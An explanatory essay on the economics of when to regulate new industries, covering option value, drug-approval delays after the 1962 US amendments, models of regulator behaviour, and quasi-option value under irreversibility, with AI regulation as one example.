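# When to regulate a new industry: the economics of acting early and waiting for information

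## The timing problem a regulator faces

The timing problem in regulation is when to write rules for an industry whose effects nobody yet knows. A government can act early on thin evidence, or it can wait for more evidence while the industry develops and risk that, before it acts, people are harmed and the industry becomes too strong to change. Legislators and agencies have faced this problem with medicines, nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops and mobile phones, and in the 2020s with artificial intelligence (AI). Economists have studied it since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns how much a decision-maker gains by postponing a step that is hard to reverse.

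Robertson describes the dilemma in *Timing the Regulatory Tightrope*, a chapter on new financial products such as cryptoassets. When a product is new, officials know little about its risks and benefits, so an early rule may well be the wrong one. The market is also small, so even a good rule protects few people, which is another reason to wait. Some years later officials know more, but by then the product has buyers and sellers who will defend it and may block a rule that would have left the public better off.

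### What officials do not know

A regulator of a new industry has no long record to work from. Officials who write rules for cars, by contrast, have decades of crash statistics and can assume that next year's cars will be much like this year's. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, lists four features that make an emerging technology hard to regulate. Information is scarce at first, and the technology keeps changing. There may be a small chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad. Firms may also react to the rule itself, for instance by finding a way around it.

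Some of the missing information does not exist until people use the product. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, give the example of a new drug. The company and the US Food and Drug Administration both have the clinical trial results, but the drug's long-term safety becomes clear only after many patients have taken it. Similarly, officials learn most about the safety of a genetically modified crop once farmers grow it. By then the company has paid for production and distribution. These are sunk costs, meaning the company cannot recover them if the decision is later reversed.

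Designs can also change faster than officials can draft rules. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in early 2021. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that the term "large language model", which refers to the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, never appeared in the proposal's hundred-odd pages. Policymakers in 2021 worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance, but three years later their main concern was language models.

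Firms usually know more than regulators do. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the European Commission had to judge whether Facebook would combine the two services. It concluded that this would be technically difficult, partly because the services identified their customers differently. Facebook went on to integrate them substantially, and the Commission later fined the company for supplying inaccurate information.

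Advice from firms is of limited help to a regulator. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must approve or refuse an innovation and gets information only from the firms involved. A newcomer earns nothing without approval, so it recommends approval whether or not the innovation is good for society, and its advice carries almost no information. The incumbent, the firm that already dominates the market, has something to lose, so its support is more credible. But it supports the innovation only if it expects to win the new market itself. As more firms compete, the incumbent is less likely to expect this, so the regulator receives credible recommendations less often. If the regulator cares mainly about avoiding harm, the probability of approval falls towards zero as the number of firms grows.

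Their historical example is FM radio in the 1930s. RCA, the dominant company in AM broadcasting, told the US Federal Communications Commission that FM signals would interfere with existing stations and with television. The Commission could not test the claim and restricted FM heavily, and listeners went without the better technology for well over a decade. The model fits such cases because it assumes that firms can make claims but cannot prove them. The argument is much weaker where a company can provide hard evidence or a small experiment is possible, as with most drugs.

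### Two kinds of waiting

"Waiting" can mean two policies with opposite effects on the industry. A regulator can defer the rule and let firms keep developing and selling without it, as when an agency announces that it will study a product for another year before proposing anything. Or it can hold back the technology and make the firms wait, through a ban, a moratorium or a requirement to obtain approval before sale. The 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their largest models for six months was a call for this second policy.

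Deferring the rule leaves people exposed to any harm from the product in the meantime, while holding back the technology deprives others of the product's benefits. Economists usually measure those lost benefits as consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they would have paid.

Ex ante regulation controls a product before sale, through approval or licensing. Ex post regulation acts after sale, by withdrawing the product or making the firm liable for damage. A regulatory sandbox lies between the two and lets selected firms test a product on real customers under supervision and relaxed rules. Deferring a new rule seldom leaves an industry without any control, since courts can still award damages. But Bryan and Teodoridis explain that a firm will experiment too little if it is liable for all the harm its experiments cause while other firms copy its successes,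 and that with no liability at all, firms race to market and neglect safety.

Which kind of waiting makes sense depends on where the information comes from. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two sources. Learning by waiting provides information as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology, but it delays the gains. Learning by doing provides information only as use grows, so it risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can recall. Some facts need both scale and time to emerge, such as a side effect that appears only in a widely used product and only after some years.

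Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and asks when a laboratory is good enough. Lab learning works well for products that behave in a test much as they do in the world, such as medicines and building materials, but badly where the harm comes from the way people respond. A new social media algorithm can look harmless over a few weeks and still change behaviour once everybody uses it. Delaying such a product also delays the evidence about its effects, while deferring the rule produces that evidence but exposes the public to possible harm.

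Economists describe learning as a change in belief. The prior belief, p, is the probability that the regulator gives to harm before the new evidence, and the posterior belief is the probability afterwards. Suppose that, if the product is harmful, a year of observation brings the harm to light with probability s, and that a harmless product never raises a false alarm. After a year without bad news the posterior belief is

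p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)].

If p and s are both one half, this comes to one third. A quiet year is reassuring but does not prove the product safe. In Gans's model of learning by doing, s is the rate of adoption. If nobody uses the product, s is zero, and the regulator's belief stays at one half however long the regulator waits. In the laboratory version, s is fixed regardless of use.

### What early and late action cost

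The Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises British ministers, heard complaints from innovators about regulation that came too early and too late, and set them out in the UK government's *Closing the Gap* (2022). An early rule may outlaw a method because the drafters had not thought of it, or impose costs on a firm that has little revenue. It may also miss the risks it should address, since many of them arise from how people interact with the product, which nobody can observe before there are customers. If the product proves harmless, the benefits the rule prevented and the money firms spent on compliance are lost.

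Early rules can also cause lock-in, in which an early design or standard persists because switching has become too costly, even if a better one exists. Regulators contributed to lock-in in nuclear reactors, for example. Revising rules promptly would reduce this damage, but revision is rare. The council cites a Deloitte study in which 86 per cent of US regulatory codes had changed once or never.

The council uses vaping as its example of a benefit from leaving a product alone. E-cigarettes escaped the strict rules on tobacco, and British smokers who switched to them improved their health. The council relies on an estimate that vaping is at least 95 per cent safer than smoking. That comparison is relevant to smokers who switch but not to teenagers who would otherwise have used neither product, so the case for having deferred the rules depends on the size of each group.

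Regulating late can do damage beyond the harm that occurs before a rule is in place. A scandal can destroy trust in a technology, so that people avoid it even after a rule has made it safe, and legislators who act after a scandal may regulate too strictly. Delay can also hurt investors and the industry itself. Companies developing fusion energy expected regulation but did not know which body would regulate them or how. They had reached the point where further work might turn out to be the wrong kind, and the uncertainty made it harder to raise money.

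An industry can also become entrenched, gaining so many users, investors and political allies that it is hard to regulate. Unlike lock-in, entrenchment is a political obstacle. Even if a better design is available and cheap, the industry can defeat a rule requiring it. The UK government's advisers found no general reason to prefer regulating too early over too late, and they expected regulators to get the timing somewhat wrong nearly every time.

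### A rule that costs 40

A small example shows what the choice depends on. A product that recently went on sale has a one-half probability of being harmful. A rule would have a sunk cost of 40. If the product is harmful, the rule prevents harm of 20 in the first year and 80 in the second. If the product is harmless, the rule achieves nothing. Future losses are not discounted, and each value is relative to never regulating.

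Acting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10, so the rule would pass a conventional cost-benefit test, which ignores the option to wait. If the regulator can defer the rule for a year, learn in the meantime whether the product is harmful, and act only if it is, waiting is worth 0.5 × (80 − 40) = 20. Waiting gives up the chance to prevent first-year harm, an expected loss of 10, but saves the cost of an unnecessary rule in half of all cases, an expected gain of 20.

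The difference between 20 and 10 is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from postponing an irreversible step so that later information can guide it. A step is irreversible if one cannot undo it, or can undo it only at a large cost. Environmental economists, who began the formal theory in 1974, call their version quasi-option value.

Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

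| Assumption | Acting now | Waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 | 0.5 × (80 − 40) = 20 |
| The regulator learns nothing during the year | 10 | 0.5 × 80 − 40 = 0 |
| Delay makes half of the second-year harm unpreventable | 10 | 0.5 × (40 − 40) = 0 |
| 30 of the 40 is recoverable if the product proves harmless | 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 | 20 |

The value of waiting depends first on how much the regulator learns. If the year brings no information, the regulator faces the same odds of harm as before, with less harm left to prevent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing when it cannot reduce ignorance. Partial learning gives waiting some value, but less than full learning would. If a year of observation reveals harm only half the time when harm exists, the regulator acts in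 one case out of four and gains 40 each time, so waiting is worth 10, the same as acting now. If the year reveals no harm, the probability of harm falls to one third, too low to justify a rule that costs 40 and can prevent only 80.

Harm can also be irreversible, which makes waiting less valuable. If delay makes a quarter of the second-year harm impossible to prevent, waiting is worth 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 10, which is no better than acting now. Entrenchment also reduces the value of waiting. If there is an even chance that the industry will be strong enough to block the rule by next year, waiting is again worth only 10.

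Waiting was valuable only because it could avoid a sunk cost, so the more of the rule's cost a regulator can recover, the weaker the reason to wait. If the regulator can recover 20 of the 40, acting now and waiting are equally good, and if it can recover 30, acting now is better.

The decision also depends on the regulator's initial estimate of the probability of harm. Under the original assumptions, acting now is better than doing nothing if that probability is above 40 per cent, but better than waiting only if it is above two thirds. Between those figures, the regulator should wait even though the rule passes a conventional cost-benefit test.

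Whether a regulator should act early or wait depends on what it will learn in the meantime and on whether the rule or the harm is harder to undo. A regulator rarely knows any of this. The two kinds of irreversibility also often favor opposite choices, since a rule that is hard to undo is a reason to wait and harm that is hard to undo is a reason to act early. This conflict later became central to arguments over precaution.

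The figures above are for deferring the rule. Suppose the regulator can instead hold the product back for a year, and the only loss is the benefits, B, that users and sellers would have had. Preventing the first year's harm is worth 10 on average. If laboratory work reveals the truth during the year, the regulator also keeps the 20 that comes from an informed choice, so holding back is worth 30 − B and beats deferring the rule whenever B is below 10. If only use can reveal the truth, the regulator learns nothing during the year, so holding back is worth 10 − B and even the immediate rule is better.

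A regulator may also approve a product and undo the approval later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren work out when that is better than refusing at the outset. In their model, nobody learns the effect of an activity until a firm undertakes it, and undoing it then costs k. Refusal is right only if the expected effect is negative and k is above a certain threshold. For example, a product that will bring society either a gain of 60 a year or a loss of 70 a year for two years, with equal probability, has an expected loss of 5 a year. Yet approving it, watching for a year and withdrawing it if it proves harmful is worth −5 + 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × k, which is positive as long as k is below 50. The threshold rises if the second period is longer or the possible outcomes are further apart, because the information is then worth more.

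This strategy can fail in two ways. First, a firm that fears a later reversal may never start a project, even one that is profitable and good for society on average. In some cases the regulator does better to promise in advance not to reopen the question. Second, the firm can raise k on purpose. Facebook's integration of WhatsApp with its own platform has made a break-up costlier, whatever the motive. Where firms can do this, the case for regulating only after the fact is weaker.

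## Drug approval before sale and the first estimates of what caution costs (1962–1979)

Economists first estimated the cost of holding back a technology by studying medicines. From 1938, a company in the United States had to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had at most 180 days to object, and the company did not have to show that the drug worked.

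In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry. Witnesses described companies that used exaggerated claims to sell slight variants of old drugs at high prices. Kefauver wanted the government to check those claims, but Congress might well have refused if not for the sedative thalidomide.

When the American application for thalidomide reached Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. The company kept sending what it considered proof of safety, and Kelsey kept asking for reliable evidence, according to the FDA's history of the case. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of babies. Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, although some American doctors had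 received it for experimental use.

Kelsey's delay of thalidomide helped partly because people in Europe and Australia were using the drug, which gave American officials evidence of its danger while they waited. If every country had held it back, only better tests could have revealed that danger.

Congress passed the Drug Amendments in October 1962. Existing law had already kept thalidomide off the US market on safety grounds, so the main change concerned efficacy. A company now had to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug had the effect claimed for it. *Public Law 87-781* (1962) defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, by qualified experts. The amendments also gave the FDA control over the design of clinical trials and removed the time limit on its decisions.

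### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A regulator can approve a harmful or useless drug (a wrongful approval, or Type I error) or refuse a good one (a wrongful refusal, or Type II error). Delaying a good drug is a wrongful refusal for patients who need it before it is approved.

Wrongful refusal is much harder to see than wrongful approval. Journalists can find and name the people a drug injures. The victims of a refusal die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from the free-market foundation FEE, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Milton Friedman argued in 1973 that regulators therefore worry only about wrongful approval.

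### Peltzman's estimate

In the same year, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate the loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound not sold before) a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The law may not have caused the fall, however, because introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed.

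Peltzman therefore needed a forecast of what companies would have done without the law. The model assumes that companies want a stock of drugs that suits the size of the market, and that each year they close part of the gap between that stock and what they already have:

new drugs this year = a + b × prescriptions + c × spending on doctors − 0.67 × existing stock

Peltzman's equation for the number of new drugs each year uses the logarithms of prescriptions and spending on doctors. Both are three-year averages centred two years earlier, because a drug took about two years to develop. Fitted to 1948–62, the equation explained 80 per cent of the variation, including the slump before the 1962 amendments. With market figures for later years, it predicted 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 to the amendments.

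The missing drugs might have been worthless, as Kefauver would have expected. To value them, Peltzman estimated how the share of prescriptions going to new drugs fell as their price rose relative to that of older drugs. The consumer surplus is then the triangle between this demand curve and the price paid:

surplus = ½ × (highest price anyone would pay − actual price) × share of prescriptions × size of market

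Both prices are multiples of the price of older drugs. Before the law this gives ½ × (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.1259 × $1.22 billion, or about $52 million a year. Afterwards it gives ½ × (1.390 − 1.094) × 0.0554 × $1.20 billion, or about $10 million. Patients thus lost the difference, $42 million a year, on the drugs that would have appeared in any one year. Peltzman treated this loss as permanent and discounted it at 10 per cent, which gives a present value of $420 million.

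Savings on useless drugs had to be subtracted from that figure. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped once doctors had tried them, but it hardly changed. New drugs introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3 per cent of prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. Peltzman estimated the waste in the first year at $0.4 million.

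Peltzman also ran a harsher test, using the American Medical Association's published drug evaluations and counting money spent on any drug with a doubtful verdict as partly or wholly wasted. By this measure, waste fell from $17 million a year before the law to $3 million after it, but even the higher figure was much less than the lost surplus. Overall, he concluded that the law cost patients as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5 billion a year they spent on prescription drugs, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had about the same effect.

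Inferring real benefit from steady sales is the most doubtful step. A doctor whose patients recover on their own can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it judged about a third of them ineffective, and an earlier stage of the review had found only 12 per cent effective for all their claims. The comparison is imperfect because Peltzman's main estimate left out combinations of existing drugs, a group that the medical association criticised heavily. Even so, the review makes it hard to believe that waste was close to zero.

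The demand curve is uncertain too. One way of fitting it implied that a 1 per cent price rise cut new drugs' share by 0.7 per cent, and another implied a cut ten times as large. Peltzman took the midpoint. Weighting the data differently reduced the estimated annual loss by about a third. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size, and Peltzman also advised readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude.

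The estimate also leaves out unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs, including thalidomide. Peltzman analysed such drugs separately and concluded that they made the law look worse. But a few years of data provide little evidence about the frequency of a disaster that may happen once in several decades.

Approval could also make drugs more valuable by certifying their quality to buyers, as Stewart (2010) points out in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*. Peltzman considered this possibility but found little support for it in the data, since new drugs had a smaller share of the market after 1962 at roughly the same relative price. The political scientist David Seidman described the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers gave to attempts to weigh the law's costs against its benefits.

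### The drug lag

William Wardell, a researcher in Rochester, New York, compared the United States with Britain, which had not adopted the American amendments, so his results do not depend on Peltzman's forecast. He found that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A shortage of good research ideas should have affected both countries. The comparison may understate the amendments' effect, because British companies also sold in America and the American rules could make a drug unprofitable to develop, which would keep it out of Britain too. The comparison does not show whether the missing drugs were any good.

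By the mid-1970s critics were calling this shortfall the "drug lag". According to an account from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, developing a drug cost $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade. The amendments cannot explain all of the rise in cost. Peltzman found that research costs per drug, after inflation, were already rising by 14.8 per cent a year before 1960, and at that rate they would have grown about sevenfold in 14 years anyway. By that estimate, the amendments roughly doubled the cost.

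The harm from delay also varies greatly with the disease. *Peltzman Revisited*, a much later study, finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits through better health and a stronger economy.

### Why approvers hold out

Even a regulator who does not mind risk has a reason to approve slowly, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows. The model treats approval as the end of a period of learning. During the review, trials produce observed harm

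X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the drug's true danger, z is random noise and σ is the strength of that noise. The regulator begins with an estimate of μ that has variance v, a measure of its uncertainty. After t years of trials the variance is

1 / (1/v + t/σ²).

If v and σ² are both 4, the variance falls to 2 after one year of trials and to 1 after three, so each additional year reduces it by less.

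In Carpenter's model, approving a drug gives the agency a one-off political benefit, A, from patients and companies who want it. From then on, harm to patients damages the agency's reputation by μ a year. With a discount rate of δ, a simple cost-benefit test would approve any drug whose estimated μ is below δA. Carpenter's agency requires a lower estimate, because approval gives up the chance to discover that the drug is more dangerous than it looks. As the uncertainty shrinks, the highest estimate the agency will accept rises towards δA.

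This is an option value of waiting, and it exists because the agency cannot undo the damage to its reputation from approving a bad drug. It can legally withdraw the drug, but Carpenter assumes that observers will still conclude that the agency should never have approved it. The earlier case for approving a product and watching it depended on k, the cost of undoing the approval. For Carpenter's regulator, k is prohibitive even where withdrawal would cost society little, so the agency may wait longer than patients would want.

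Several familiar patterns follow from this. The agency rarely approves drugs immediately, and some drugs are never approved or formally rejected. Drugs for large, well-organised groups of patients get through review faster, as AIDS drugs did in the 1980s and early 1990s. Companies with many earlier applications also get quicker decisions, because the agency starts out less uncertain about them. Critics could easily mistake these quicker decisions for evidence that large firms control the regulator.

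Carpenter's explanation applies only when new information is still arriving. Yet the FDA has taken a long time to decide on drugs whose trials had ended, and it eventually approved nearly all of them. Suraj Malladi's *Judged in Hindsight* (2020) offers a reason. The regulator in its model has no idea how likely a drug is to be good, but knows that the drug's quality will eventually become known and that critics will then compare the decision with the best one in hindsight. The regulator chooses a degree of approval, y, between 0 (never) and 1 (immediately and everywhere). A value in between can mean delayed approval or approval in only some markets.

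Take a simple version in which criticism grows in proportion to the mistake. If a bad drug could do harm of at most L and a good one could bring a benefit of at most G, the worst criticism is yL for a bad drug and (1 − y)G for a good one. The regulator keeps the larger of these as small as possible by making them equal:

y = G / (G + L).

With L = 60 and G = 40, y is 0.4 and the worst criticism is 24. Immediate approval would risk criticism of up to 60, and refusal up to 40. A regulator who maximised the expected benefit to patients would have no reason to choose anything in between, because no new information will arrive. It would approve the drug if the expected effect was positive and refuse it otherwise. Delay here protects the regulator from blame but has no option value for the public.

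If Friedman were right and nobody criticised a wrongful refusal, G would be zero and the regulator would approve nothing. Partial approval makes sense only if the regulator fears both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. Malladi assumes that a drug's quality becomes known whatever this regulator does, for instance through use in another country. That assumption fits a drug on sale abroad much better than a product that every country keeps off the market.

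### A different threshold for each disease

Carpenter and Malladi explain how regulators behave but not how strict they should be. In a standard trial, a drug succeeds if its result passes a threshold that an ineffective drug would pass by chance 2.5 per cent of the time. The threshold is usually the same for every disease, and medicine adopted this convention from other fields, particularly manufacturing.

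Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated which bar would do patients the least expected harm. They gave wrongful approval a cost of c₁ = 0.07 per patient, an estimate of the burden of side effects from medical treatment in the United States. The cost of wrongful refusal, c₂, is the severity of the disease:

c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of patients).

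They assumed a one-half chance that the drug works. They also counted the harm to trial patients who take an ineffective drug, and the delay that each additional trial patient causes for everybody else if the drug is effective. For a trial of a given size, these costs imply a best bar of

λ = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d,

where d is the average result of an effective drug and both λ and d are in standard errors. For pancreatic cancer c₂ is 0.71 and d is 2.83, so λ is about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. More than a quarter of ineffective drugs would clear it.

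| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The final version, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), gives 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The usual 2.5 per cent is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer.

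The high figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on the assumption that an effective drug would have removed the whole burden of the disease for every patient who missed it. If the drug removed only a tenth of that burden, the same method would put the best threshold at about 3.5 per cent, close to current practice.

A looser threshold would also change which drugs companies test. If a trial costs C and approval brings revenue R, a company can profit from testing a useless drug whenever the threshold is above C/R, as *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) explains. Suppose a trial costs $200 million, the estimate in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), and approval would bring in $1 billion. C/R is then 20 per cent, so at a threshold of 27.9 per cent companies could profit from testing drugs they knew to be useless,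 and the assumption that half of all tested drugs work would soon be wrong. The 2023 paper recommends a threshold of roughly C/(4R), which is 5 per cent in this example and looser for drugs that would earn less.

An FDA official told Pharmalot, a drug industry news site, that Lo's analysis was "overly simplistic" and that the agency already had ways to speed up drugs for life-threatening diseases. The agency has since moved some way towards such calculations. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), its 2026 draft guidance lets companies in certain agreed cases use trial designs that do not keep to a fixed rate of wrongful approval.

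### Why drugs are an easy case

Calculations of this kind are possible only because companies can run controlled trials before sale. In these trials, a company assigns volunteers at random to the new drug or to a placebo or older treatment, then compares the two groups. The 1962 law required such trials before a drug could be sold, so the delay it imposed produced information. A law that only kept every new drug off the market for five years would have harmed patients as much and given regulators far less information.

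Other features of drugs also make them suited to testing before sale. The molecule does not change after approval, so the evidence stays relevant. One patient's response seldom depends on how many others take the drug, so a trial of a few thousand people can stand in for use by millions. The company pays for the trial because it cannot sell the drug without one. A social media algorithm, which Gans gives as an example of a product that is hard to test well in a laboratory, has few of these advantages.

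Even drug trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 2,400 people has only about a one-in-five chance of including at least one case.

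## Irreversible steps and the value of postponing them (1974–1985)

Building a motorway through an old forest is irreversible, whereas a regulator that approves a bad drug can later take it off the market. In the 1970s economists began to study irreversible decisions, and their work became the formal theory of when to postpone them.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher began *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution had treated "a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic". For example, an analyst who did not know whether the damage would be 0 or 100 would assume it was 50. Arrow and Fisher examined how this shortcut affects a decision about developing wild land when more will be known later about the value of leaving it wild.

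The French economist Claude Henry reached the same result independently. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), he considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Even a risk-neutral planner will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace each uncertain quantity with its average. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

Arrow and Fisher's result was new because it held even for a decision-maker who was indifferent to risk. Since 1964 economists had used the term "option value" for the extra amount that people might pay to keep a park available in case they wanted to visit it. That amount depends on how people feel about risk, and later work found that it could be negative. Arrow and Fisher's gain comes only from being able to use later information, and they called it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from option value.

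In these models the planner decides whether to let developers in, so postponing means holding back the technology. The same arithmetic applies if the irreversible step is a costly rule, like the earlier one that costs 40, and postponing means deferring that rule.

### Two periods and one tract of land

*Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) contains the simplest version of the argument. A planner controls a tract of wild land for two periods. Developing it in the first period brings a known gain of B. In the second period, developed land brings a gain of G with probability p, or a loss of L with probability 1 − p. These figures are net of what the wild land would have been worth, so undeveloped land counts as zero. The planner can develop in either period but cannot restore the land afterwards. Gains are proportional to the area developed, so the best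 choice is always to develop all of the land or none of it.

The value of developing at once is

B + pG − (1 − p)L.

Later information cannot change this, because the planner has no decision left to make. The value of waiting does depend on it. If the planner will learn nothing before the second period, waiting is worth

the larger of pG − (1 − p)L and 0,

since the planner will then either develop on the same odds or leave the land alone. If the planner will learn which outcome is coming, waiting is worth

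pG,

because an informed planner develops only when the gain is coming. Quasi-option value is the difference between these two values of waiting.

Suppose that B is 10, and that development brings either a gain of 100 with probability 0.6 or a loss of 80 with probability 0.4 in the second period. Developing now is worth 10 + 60 − 32 = 38. A planner who ignores future information values waiting at 60 − 32 = 28, and so develops now. But if the planner will learn the outcome before deciding in the second period, waiting is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, because the planner will develop only if the outcome is a gain. Waiting is then the better choice, and quasi-option value is 60 − 28 = 32.

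The planner who develops calculates the average correctly but too early. That planner averages the gain and the loss, which gives 28, and then chooses between 28 and 0. A planner who waits for the information chooses first, which gives 100 or 0, and the average of those is 60. The average of the best choices can never be lower than the best choice on the average, so the mistake always favours immediate development. The calculation does not assume that the planner dislikes risk.

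The result does not depend on the research favouring the wild land. Graham-Tomasi makes this point about tropical rainforests in a review, also called *Quasi-Option Value* (1993). The prospect of better research is a reason to conserve more of these forests today, even though that research might show they are worth less than people now believe.

Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a tax that would correct the planner's mistake. A planner who uses averages would choose correctly after subtracting 32 from the value of developing, which reduces it from 38 to 6, or 22 less than the 28 for waiting. The difference is also 22 when the planner compares 60 with 38.

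That 22 is also the most the planner should pay for the research, because without it the planner would develop and get 38, and with it the planner waits and gets 60. The 22 is easy to confuse with the quasi-option value of 32. Fisher and Hanemann (1989) explain in *Option Value* that quasi-option value is what the information is worth to somebody who has already decided to wait. It is never smaller than what the information is worth to somebody who is still free to develop.

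### When the irreversible step is right

Arrow and Fisher wrote that the fact that an action is irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Irreversibility reduces the action's benefits, and the planner then weighs the remaining benefits against the costs in the usual way.

If the first-period gain in the example were 40 instead of 10, developing now would be worth 68 and waiting 60. The planner should then develop, even though quasi-option value is still 32 and there is a four-in-ten chance of regretting it. Whenever the average second-period outcome is positive, the planner should develop now only if the first-period gain is larger than quasi-option value. The later gains don't affect the comparison, because a planner who waits can still have them.

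Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper applies this rule to a partly real case. In the 1970s a deliberate search found a perennial wild relative of maize in the remote mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Ploughing or modern hybrids could easily have wiped it out first. Fisher and Hanemann supposed that preserving such a habitat had a 25 per cent chance of leading to a cheaper crop, worth at most $6.82 billion, and that developing it had a 90 per cent chance of some benefit, worth at most $7 billion.

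On average, the future benefit of development was $3.111 billion and that of preservation $0.763 billion, so a conventional comparison strongly favoured development. Quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so developing at once was justified only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. This figure depends on the assumed ranges, which nobody had estimated from surveys of the area. Still, a fairly small quasi-option value can matter a good deal, because it is compared only with the gain from one period.

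Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a government should start by spending less on a policy if it may be unable to cut the spending later, and more if it may be unable to raise it. If both are possible, the best initial spending can be either lower or higher. The economist Robert Pindyck later combined irreversible policy and irreversible damage in a single model.

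### How much to commit now

Few decisions are all or nothing. A planner can pave part of a valley, and a regulator can license ten plants instead of a hundred. Hanemann warns in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the simple conclusions need changing when development can be partial. More generally, Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that the prospect of better information does not always call for a smaller commitment now.

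Epstein compares two decision-makers who are equally uncertain today and differ only in the evidence they will receive before making a second decision. One will receive better evidence than the other, in the strict sense that anyone who used it, for any decision, would do at least as well as with the other's evidence.

The wild land shows how the argument works. Let q be the planner's belief, at the start of the second period, that development will bring the gain of 100. If the planner has already developed the land, the expected result is 100q − 80(1 − q), or 180q − 80. Having kept the land wild is useful only if this is negative, so the value of having kept it is

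the larger of 80 − 180q and 0.

This value is zero when q is above 4/9 and rises steadily as q falls below it. It is zero at the original belief of 0.6, so a planner who expects to learn nothing has no reason to keep the land. Perfect information moves q to 1 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, so the average value is 0.4 × 80 = 32, the quasi-option value found above.

Weaker evidence changes beliefs less. Suppose a study will detect a coming loss half the time and never raises a false alarm. With probability 0.2 it reports a loss, so q falls to 0 and having kept the land is worth 80. Otherwise q rises to 0.75 and having kept the land is worth nothing. Quasi-option value is 0.2 × 80 = 16, and waiting is worth 28 + 16 = 44, still more than 38. Waiting is better only if the study detects more than about 31 per cent of coming losses.

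A study that could only move the planner's belief to 0.5 or 0.7 would have no value, however careful it was, because the planner would develop in either case. Epstein makes the same point about a planner deciding how much farmland to turn into highway. Losing information leaves that planner worse off only if the planner can no longer distinguish findings that would have led to different decisions.

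Epstein's theorem generalises the calculation. It depends on how the extra future value of committing slightly less today varies with the belief that the decision-maker will hold later. If the curve relating the two is convex (bends upwards), better information raises its average, so the commitment today should be smaller. If the curve is concave (bends downwards), the commitment should be larger. If it is convex in some places and concave in others, the answer depends on the particular evidence.

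When a planner is deciding how much farmland to pave for highways, the curve always bends upwards, so the planner should pave less now if good evidence is coming. The same is true of a manufacturer that can order machines early at a low price or later, when it knows more about demand, at a higher price. In both cases the decision-maker adds to the same stock at two dates and cannot reduce it.

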